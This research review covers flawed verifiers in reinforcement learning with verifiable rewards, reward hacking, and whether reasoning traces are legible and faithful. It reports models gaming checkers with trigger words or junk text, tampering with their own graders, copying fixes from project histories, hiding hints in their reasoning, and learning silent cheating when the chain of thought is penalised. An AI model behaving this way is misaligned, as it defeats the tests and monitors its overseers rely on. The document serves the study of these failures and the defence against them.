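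A program that compares answers with a key errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example. Seven islands each have a one-in-five chance of holding treasure, and the question asks for the probability that exactly four do. The key has 448/15625. The model gave the equivalent decimal, 0.028672, but the program rejected it because its rule required a fraction.

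Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used mathematics verifiers. When these programs accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected about 14% of right answers on average, 22% on a harder collection, and over 40% on general science questions, where "3 hours" may have to match "180 minutes". They reject more of the right answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. GPT-4o judged which answers were actually right, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

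*TinyV* (2025) attributes the rejection of correct answers mainly to ordinary words in the answer or the key. *Checking the Checkers* found that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers it examined were correct. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the verifier's settings. The same survey describes four configurations of common verifiers that accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the key. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

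One remedy is to have a small language model recheck the answers the program rejects. This raised the average score of Huang and colleagues' model from 55.0% to 57.3% and added about a quarter to the training time. Models can also learn on their own to avoid rejection. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, a model began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English.

### Wrong answers that pass

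Language models used as verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, a third of the total. But *Checking the Checkers* lists a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones.

Unit tests can reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. *CodeContests-O* (2026) points out that a problem may have several valid outputs, so a test that accepts only one rejects correct programs. Checking the logic of the output instead fixes many of these errors but lets slightly more wrong programs through. The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. *CodeContests+* (2025) scored tests against programs already known to be right or wrong. With a quarter as many tests as an older collection,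 it had over 80% more problems whose tests were accurate enough.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong fixes in real training data. The dataset contained an agent's attempts to repair software, and its developers had kept only those that passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the fixes, each alongside its reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on an input described in the bug report. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of a list, but a model acting as reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 fixes to be wrong. In a second public collection, the figure was 5.4%.

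### Tests that experts had approved

Careful human review doesn't reliably prevent such faults. The best evidence comes from two audits that OpenAI published in 2026. Both covered evaluation sets, which developers use to test models rather than train them. But developers also build training tasks from the same material, bug fixes and tests from public software projects, and in far larger numbers.

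For SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 of these that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is at least 16% of the full set.

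Most of the faulty tests were too strict. In one problem, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. In another, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes every task in the benchmark as human-verified. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A panel of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither could find faults that the filter had missed. An independent audit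 of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

The failures an audit finds depend on where it starts. OpenAI started from SWE-bench Verified problems that a model kept failing, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. Rajan took 49 tasks from the same benchmark and had models write wrong fixes designed to pass the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. These figures should be discounted somewhat because Rajan showed the models part of the reference fix and counted a fix as wrong if its behaviour differed at all from the reference. Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0% when it wasn't shown part of the reference fix. When it was, but only differences on cases in the bug report counted, the rate was 21.8%.

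### How a small error rate spoils many rewards

A test suite that accepts 5% of wrong answers sounds fairly good. But suppose a model truly solves 10% of its tasks. In 1,000 attempts it gives 100 right answers and 900 wrong ones, and the tests accept 45 of the wrong ones. If they also accept every right answer, 145 answers earn a reward, and 45 of those, or 31%, are wrong. The share depends heavily on how hard the tasks are:

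| Tasks truly solved | Right answers rewarded, per 1,000 attempts | Wrong answers rewarded | Share of rewards that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 1% | 10 | about 50 | 83% |

When tests accept wrong answers, GRPO makes the problem worse on hard tasks, which are the ones developers most want for training. If every answer in a group is wrong and the tests accept one, that answer gets the same large advantage as a lone correct answer would.

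### What the errors do to training

Some errors do surprisingly little harm. Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share r of right ones, at random. A right answer earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a, so being right is worth

J = 1 − a − r

If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of right ones, J is 0.81 (1 minus the two error rates). *Checking the Checkers* describes a theory that predicts learning at a speed proportional to J, no learning when J is 0, and collapse when J is negative. Results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this fairly well. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2, the model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% for accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, when J was still 0.4.

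Real tests don't err at random, since a wrong program that passes a weak test will pass it every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect by training two versions of a small coding model on the same 250 short problems, one rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using a generated set of about 105 per problem. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and committed to the main analysis in advance.

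The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but after training the two versions scored only 0.20 points apart on new problems. About half of the mistaken rewards went to code that was actually wrong, and most of the rest reflected quirks of the tests. The wrong programs passed at about the same rate throughout training, and the untrained model had already produced the same wrong outputs. Training therefore seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for weak tests. This is reassuring, but the main model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model may be better at finding flaws in the tests.

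### When a model learns to use the flaw

Reward hacking requires a verifier flaw that the model can trigger repeatedly. In a controlled experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, researchers altered an arithmetic verifier to accept any answer containing a particular word. The model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. A flaw that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little from it.

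Huang and colleagues saw reward hacking arise even though they had not planted a flaw. They fine-tuned a small language model to judge mathematics answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed test. They then used it as a second check on answers that the rule-based program rejected. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while the true quality of the answers fell. The model being trained had learned to submit a single symbol or long meaningless text, which the judge accepted.

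A judge that gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning remained reliable in the same kind of training. The researchers suggest that misleading text in an answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, so a judge that writes none is harder to exploit. Size alone did not reliably protect a judge. The researchers' planted attacks succeeded 12% of the time against a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model and 1.2% of the time against a general model of the same size.

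Agents have more ways to cheat because they can act on the computer where they are graded. In another experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, a small model that could alter its own grader ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and actually solved only 1.2% of the problems. In a test of tool use, exploit rates across 13 frontier models ranged from 0 to 22.3%.

An agent can also pass a sound test by copying an existing fix instead of working one out. Better tests wouldn't catch this, because the copied fix is correct. According to a vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026), the coding company Cursor audited successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that in 63% of them the model had found the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*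 notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark over copying from project histories.

Models can learn hacking from one another. *Checking the Checkers* describes six models that were first trained on example traces, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Keeping only the examples that really solved the task prevented this.

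Hacking can also affect a model's behaviour outside the training tasks. Rajan cites a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as finding that hacking learned in production coding environments leads to broader misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend. Zhang adds that this effect comes about through cheating, which is absent when a model writes wrong code in an honest attempt. A weak test may therefore carry less of this risk than a grader the model can tamper with, although Zhang's experiment did not test this.

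### Sampling, repairing and stopping

Reward hacking can't be detected from the training reward, because the reward rises whether the model improves or cheats. Someone has to regrade high-reward answers by other means. Huang and colleagues did this at every checkpoint, using 1,000 training questions and GPT-4o as the second grader. The point where the two scores diverged showed when the run should have stopped.

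Developers can also look for weak tests before training. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each problem 16 times, then counted the answers that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Problems with more of these answers tended to produce more wrong rewards later, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the wrong rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers*.

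Occasionally using a better verifier may not be enough once a model has found a flaw. In the arithmetic experiment, switching to a fully reliable verifier every tenth step didn't prevent collapse under the worst flaws. Preventing collapse required a reliable verifier every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

Repairs take a lot of skilled labour. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks. That averages about 33 minutes per task across the full set. At the same rate, the 24,667 coding tasks behind *DeepSeek-V3.2* would take about 13,600 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work for one engineer. Even after the repairs, Sonnet 5.5 got wrong fixes past the tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

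Some tasks are not worth repairing. Rajan scored 50 tasks on criteria including how well their tests separated right from wrong fixes, how easy the tasks were to exploit and how useful they were for training. Based on the scores, 38 tasks should be kept, 11 repaired and one removed. A person had chosen in advance how much weight each criterion carried.

### Models as auditors

Models now do much of this work, and they make many mistakes. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block known wrong fixes, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the reference fix. A model judge declared seven of eight exploitable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

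The remedy was to run each new test on the reference fix and the wrong fix, and keep the test only if the reference fix passed and the wrong one failed. With this rule, Rajan's system produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data. The check is automatic, but it needs a correct reference fix, and programmers still write many of those.

Running code can show that two fixes behave differently, but a person or model still has to decide whether the difference matters. In Rajan's audit of training data, models made all of these decisions. One model called 60 fixes wrong and another called 88 wrong, and they agreed on 56, so the share of wrong fixes could be anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5%. Adding more model reviewers may help less than expected. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine frontier judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent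 votes.

The audit also contained errors. An earlier version of Rajan's paper reported that 28.6% of the SWE-bench tasks (14) were exploitable, but on three of them the supposed exploit was the correct fix. Removing those three lowered the rate to 22.4%.

OpenAI's second audit kept more people in the process. Its agents ran tests and inspected files, a researcher read their summaries and decided, and five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, forming their own views before seeing the agents' analysis. The engineers and agents chose overlapping categories of fault in 74% of cases, but the engineers were more likely to call a task broken. They disagreed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. OpenAI considers the agents' labels conservative, but missing these faults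 is a problem because a model can exploit such tests in training.

Developers can also watch a model's reasoning trace for signs of hacking, if the trace shows them.

### Are verifiable rewards safer than reward models?

DeepSeek's work on R1 showed that a model can exploit a learned reward, but some researchers claim that verifiable rewards avoid this problem. *Checking the Checkers* quotes an earlier survey that describes RLVR as effectively free of reward hacking, on the grounds that a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

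Automatic checks can miss whether a model did the intended task. A compiler establishes that a program can run, but tests must check whether it does its job. A proof checker such as Lean establishes that a proof fits a formal statement, but the statement may not express the intended problem. An audit of five collections of formal problems listed 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Even a fixed rule can reward the wrong thing. In a logic task where the program checked only the final labels, models learned to list the labels without working out the rule behind them, and did so on up to 74% of the hard problems.

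The claim is strongest for mathematics with short answers and a correct key. The checking program almost never accepts a wrong answer in this case. Its main fault is rejecting right answers, which slows learning but gives the model little to exploit. The claim is weaker for code, where safety depends on how thorough the tests are and whether the model can access the grader. The claim hardly applies when the "verifier" is a language model, which has the same weakness as a reward model.

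The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. For agents that use tools over many steps, the survey found audits of the graders but no studies of what happens when a model is trained using those graders.

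## Are learned reasoning traces harder to read than written ones?

Legibility is how easily a person can follow a trace. A trace may be hard to follow because it mixes languages, uses words oddly, leaves out steps or goes on too long. A legible trace can still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

Before reasoning models, training kept a model's working readable almost as a side effect. People wrote the example answers for other people, mostly in one language, and human judges then favoured answers they could follow. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured one result of this by giving models the MATH-500 problems in Chinese. Only 8.4% of the answers from DeepSeek-V3, a chat model trained this way, switched between Chinese and English at all.

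Some developers also rewarded the reasoning steps. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) lists Lightman et al. (2023) among the methods that used reward models for this. If a reward model learns from people's labels on individual steps, the model in training has to write steps that people would accept. Checking answers against a key doesn't require this, which is a reason to expect RLVR to produce worse prose.

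### How DeepSeek rewrote R1-Zero's traces

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed Chinese and English. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the mixing occurred because most of the base model's pretraining text was in those two languages.

To make R1's reasoning traces easier to read, DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions several times each. It kept the traces that had a correct answer and a readable format, and discarded those that repeated themselves or mixed languages. Annotators rewrote some of the remaining traces in a conversational style. A language model then used their before-and-after pairs as examples to rewrite more traces, which people checked. DeepSeek also used DeepSeek-V3 to translate traces into the language of the question.

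R1-Zero gave only the answer after a long trace. DeepSeek-V3 therefore wrote a short worked solution for each example, under instructions not to add any step or conclusion that wasn't in the trace.

In the new style, R1 more often writes "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns. DeepSeek says it chose this style mainly for the product, because users find a trace more intuitive and engaging when it sounds like a person thinking. It also warns that the style may lead to unwarranted trust. According to DeepSeek, the vivid reasoning patterns mostly reflect its own engineering and don't show that the model has humanlike intelligence.

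For general requests such as writing, DeepSeek asked for traces that open with a discussion of who the user is and what they need, and that use short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. R1's traces are therefore partly learned from reward and partly edited, which complicates every test that uses them as examples of learned reasoning.

### A reward for staying in one language

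Editing the examples wasn't enough, because models that started from the edited traces still began mixing languages during reinforcement learning. That is why R1's training included the small extra reward for language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek adds the share of the trace that is in the target language to the reward for a correct answer, which is worth 1. Leaving aside the reward for format, a right answer whose trace is 90% in the target language earns 1.9, while a wrong answer with a trace entirely in that language earns 1. Correctness usually counts for more. But if all 16 answers in a group are right, their rewards differ only because of language. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a difference of one or two percentage points can produce a full-sized update.

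To measure how much the language reward lowers performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas the model trained without it strayed further from the target language as training went on. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower.

This is modest evidence from a single small model, and later papers have sometimes overstated it. Li and colleagues, for example, write that discouraging language mixing in DeepSeek-R1 lowered its accuracy, but the experiment used a much smaller model, whose mathematics scores held up.

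Their own measurements on the Chinese version of MATH-500 are more informative. The two QwQ models in the table below are reasoning models from Alibaba.

| Model | Answers with a switch | Switches per problem | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
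| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the training stage that causes frequent language switching. But on the English version of the problems, all six models switched in fewer than 1% of their answers, so an English-speaking user would rarely notice.

R1-Zero switched languages less often than R1, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they had each model always choose the most probable next token. DeepSeek avoids this setting for long reasoning because it makes models repeat themselves and gives unstable results.

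The last column suggests another explanation. R1-Zero wrote more than twice as much of its text in the other language as R1 did, so its switches must have lasted much longer, while R1 inserted many short phrases. DeepSeek's reward counts words, so a stray English term barely lowers it, but a page of English lowers it a lot. R1's pattern is about what one would expect from such a reward.

### What human readers and a model judge made of them

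In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked people to rate four kinds of reasoning trace and separately tested how well a smaller model performed after training on each kind. Each question came with a passage of facts and was about events that overlapped in time. One or two of the facts were usually enough to answer it.

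The researchers compared R1's traces with summaries of them in under 100 words, explanations a model wrote afterwards, and short, correct traces a program built from the relevant facts. For each kind, 25 people read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
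| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| How mentally demanding? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| How frustrating or stressful? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People found R1's traces the hardest to follow by a wide margin. Yet fine-tuning on them produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, while the program-built traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should stop expecting one text to serve both the model and its users. *Position* (2025), from the same group, argues against calling such text "thinking".

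The study can't show whether learned traces are harder to read than human-written ones, because none of the four kinds of trace came from a person solving the problem. Length may explain much of the difference. R1 can write at length about a question that a single fact settles, which is tiring to read even if every sentence is clear. A fairer test would train one copy of a base model on people's worked solutions and another with RLVR, then have people check both models' traces on the same hard problems.

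*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) got a very different result using a model as the reader. The Google DeepMind researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade traces from 0 (gibberish, or a different language from the prompt) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). The questions came from AIME, GPQA and other difficult tests. R1 scored 99.2% of the maximum. Qwen3 235B scored lowest of the five models, at 97.3%, and no trace scored below 2.

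When the researchers garbled good traces, for instance by encoding them or rewriting them in an invented language, the judge's scores fell to half marks or less, so it wasn't simply scoring everything highly.

A rating of 3.46 is about 62% of the way from 1 to 5, so the human readers rated R1 much lower than Gemini did. But the two tests measure different things. The DeepMind scale doesn't penalise a trace for being long or taking wrong turns, which probably bothered the human readers most, and Gemini doesn't get tired. The researchers also graded only traces that led to correct answers, because a model having difficulty with a problem may write confused text. This separates legibility from ability but excludes the traces in which a person would be looking for a mistake. R1's sentences are mostly understandable, but its traces can still be tedious to read.

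### Whether a trace helps a weaker model

Roytburg and colleagues tested how useful a trace is to a less capable reader, again using models in place of people. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They then showed a small model longer and longer opening parts of a trace and had it finish the problem each time.

The trace's score is the small model's average accuracy over all these lengths. If the model succeeds 20% of the time with a quarter of the trace, 40% with half, 60% with three quarters and 80% with all of it, the score is 50%. A trace that skips steps the small model can't fill in will score badly, even if its sentences are clear.

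OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but its traces ranked 11th for helpfulness. In the DeepMind test, it had scored 99.7% for legibility, although the judge noted cases where it left out the derivation of its answer, which can keep a readable trace from being very helpful.

Across the models, accuracy and helpfulness had a correlation of −0.39, and adjusting for length hardly changed it. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third for helpfulness, so a strong model can still write helpful traces. Both wrote long traces with a lot of repetition and backtracking, which tires human readers but may be what helps a small model.

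Imitation doesn't guarantee a helpful trace either. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model learned from examples that included reasoning from R1's training, yet it came tenth.

### What a summary lets a reader check

Users of many closed models never see the reasoning trace. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because those models' APIs provide only summaries. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) puts the typical summary from GPT-5.4 mini at about a quarter as long as its hidden reasoning.

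A reader can use a summary to redo a calculation, look up a claimed fact, or check whether the stated steps support the answer. The ratings in Bhambri and colleagues' study suggest that summaries make these checks easier. But a clear summary isn't evidence of a clear trace, because a reader can't tell from it whether the model tried six approaches and dropped five, changed language halfway, or skipped a step that the summary supplies.

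Hidden traces also make it hard to study the newest models. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra states only the crucial steps and skips elementary ones, but the researchers did not have its raw traces. If the raw traces are similar, a beginner might not be able to follow them, though an expert might like their brevity.

Some of the published raw reasoning text is very strange. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The fragment contains the line "Ear illusions" shortly before an announcement of the final code steps. One fragment can't show how common such text is.

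Odd wording also appears in text meant for users. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land". A translation tool made by users turns this into "Only owners can merge". People also share instructions telling models to write in simplified technical English.

### How far the wording can drift

Sullivan and Koller offer a mathematical account of why this happens. They define language drift as the KL divergence between what people would write and what the model writes:

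drift = average of ln(probability under human writing / probability under the model)

The average is over the traces and answers people would give. Drift is large when the model gives them very low probability.

An outcome reward doesn't limit how far a model's reasoning trace drifts from human writing, because the model could write the trace in a private code and receive the same reward for the same answers. Supervised fine-tuning limits this drift by moving the model towards a fixed set of examples, though these may already differ considerably from human writing if another model wrote them.

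In RLVR, the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model doesn't always limit how far the model drifts overall. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement.

The proof shows that unlimited drift is possible under RLVR, not that it will occur. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, RLVR caused more drift than SFT on tasks that were new to the model, where training couldn't just strengthen a method the model already had. In one example, a small Llama model trained on school word problems confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. Separate runs with the same starting model and data also developed different ways of writing, so learning to read one run's traces might not help with another's.

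They also prove that limiting drift caps the reward a model can reach, and suggest that models at the frontier can't have readable traces without losing performance. The proof doesn't settle this, because their measure counts accuracy as drift.

Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and make one particular mistake 10% of the time. A model that writes just as they do, but makes the mistake only 1% of the time, has a drift of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.14. If it makes the mistake 0.01% of the time, the drift is about 0.60. As the mistake rate approaches zero, the drift grows without limit, even though every trace still reads like a person's.

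Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that on tasks most people fail, a model that kept to human reasoning would have to attach right answers to wrong arguments, which would change what the arguments mean. However, the model could favour the few sound arguments that people write, or put a new argument in ordinary words, as mathematicians do.

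### What readability costs

The evidence suggests that legibility depends mostly on training choices, and that keeping a trace in one language reduces performance only slightly. Mixing languages can still help a model that has learned to do it. When Li and colleagues blocked English words while QwQ-32B-Preview answered the Chinese MATH-500 problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points. Some switches are efficient because the English word is shorter and clearer. For example, "undefined" takes one token in English, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. In a separate training run, mixed-language answers tended to score higher than single-language answers to the same question, so GRPO reinforced the mixing.

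On fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam, however, blocking English raised accuracy. Blocking a language after training is also a harsh test, because the model has learned to rely on that language. DeepSeek's test of a language reward during training is more relevant to a developer deciding how to train a model.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that other results are mixed too. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) deliberately used English traces that kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. In most cases, these worked better than traces in either language alone. A Korean reader with good English could follow them, so a mixed-language trace isn't necessarily illegible.

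Training data can also largely determine which language a trace is in. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) trained a model on English reasoning and data in ten other languages together. On three tests in those languages, the model reasoned in the prompt's language 95 to 100% of the time. When the parameters of separately trained models were averaged instead, the resulting models did so 17 to 59% of the time, and their accuracy was at most a few points higher.

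Making the steps easy to check seems to involve a bigger trade-off. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained small verifier models to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. Both the clarity and the ability to mislead carried over to people, who, working under time pressure, got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky one's as training went on.

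*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses the accuracy models lose when they are trained to make their solutions easy to check. It attributes the loss partly to training one model for both correctness and checkability, so it leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to translate the solution into a checkable form. The paper reports clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but it does not test them on human readers.

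## Do learned traces show how the model reached its answer?

Faithfulness is how closely a trace reflects what led the model to its answer, regardless of how easy the trace is to read. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect the model's behaviour from the trace, and a trace can have either property without the other.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) uses an invented case to show how a trace can be unfaithful but still informative (CoT is short for chain of thought). A model gets a mathematics problem that is too hard for it, along with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It fails to solve the problem, writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7, and answers 23. The trace isn't strictly faithful, because there was no dream, but anyone reading it can tell that the model didn't solve the problem. Conversely, a trace that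 recorded every real step in abbreviations only the model understood would be faithful but useless to an observer.

### Why an answer key leaves the trace alone

The verifier in RLVR checks only the answer, so a trace that mentions a shortcut earns the same reward as one that leaves it out. Training therefore doesn't directly favour either truth or concealment. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the trace to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Training shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. A trace may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

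This changes if the grader reads the trace. Suppose a model attempts a coding task three times, and the developer subtracts half a point from the reward whenever the trace mentions cheating. The table shows the rewards and the GRPO advantages with and without that penalty.

| Attempt | Reward from tests only | Advantage | Reward with the penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, and the trace mentions it | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
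| Cheats, and the trace doesn't mention it | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Makes an honest attempt and fails | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.22 |

The penalty changes GRPO from reinforcing both kinds of cheating equally to reinforcing only the silent kind. The developer wanted less cheating, but the penalty mainly removes the evidence of it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company has seen this in its own experiments.

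### What models admit about hints

Researchers can't directly observe what caused an answer, so they try to cause one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, so they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 for models without reasoning training, such as GPT-3.5. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes hints such as a supposed expert's opinion, or earlier examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons in their traces.

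Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, the hint was acknowledged in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

These rates are low, but chat models do worse. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) describe a question about which culture built temple mounds. Without a hint, the model correctly answers "Mississippian". When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switches to that answer. In one trace it says it should respect the professor's choice, while in another it only claims that the Hohokam were known for their mounds.

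The table shows how often the trace acknowledged each kind of hint after the model had switched.

| Hint | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 2% |
| A black square beside the right answer in earlier examples, and beside one option now | 25% | 3% |
| An answer that the model appears to have given already | 6% | 0% |
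| A user asking "Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, the chat model with the same base as R1, acknowledged the professor's opinion only 7% of the time. Chua and Evans suspect that preference tuning is partly responsible. A reward model isn't shown how the model would have answered without the hint, so it may score a confident false justification higher than a trace that wavers and then defers to a professor. They had GPT-4o score both kinds of trace, and it strongly preferred the unfaithful ones. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward models that developers used.

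R1's rate ranges from almost zero to 59% depending on the hint, so no single percentage describes how faithful the model is. Rates also differed widely between models in Young's own experiment, in which he gave 12 open reasoning models 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. Acknowledgment rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

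A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. That seems too strong, because a final answer usually leaves out most of what is in the trace, and a keyword match may show only that a trace mentions the hint, not that it describes the hint as affecting the answer. Still, someone who reads only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgments.

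The test has other weaknesses:

- The result depends on who judges the traces. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave Young rates up to 12.9 points apart.
- Models change their answers 1 to 5% of the time for no particular reason, according to Chua and Evans, so a few of the silent switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.
- A hint might make a model reconsider an option that it then finds genuine reasons to choose. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.
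- Newer models take hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic as finding its tests less informative for Claude Opus 4 for this reason, although the post itself defends such tests.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful traces, at fairly low rates, in response to ordinary prompts without planted hints.

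### When training rewards the shortcut

Chen and colleagues also measured acknowledgment during reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they found that faithfulness improved at first, then levelled off well before it was complete. Chua and Evans suggest that it improved early on because writing down a relevant fact, such as the professor's opinion, lets the model weigh it, which can help it get the right answer.

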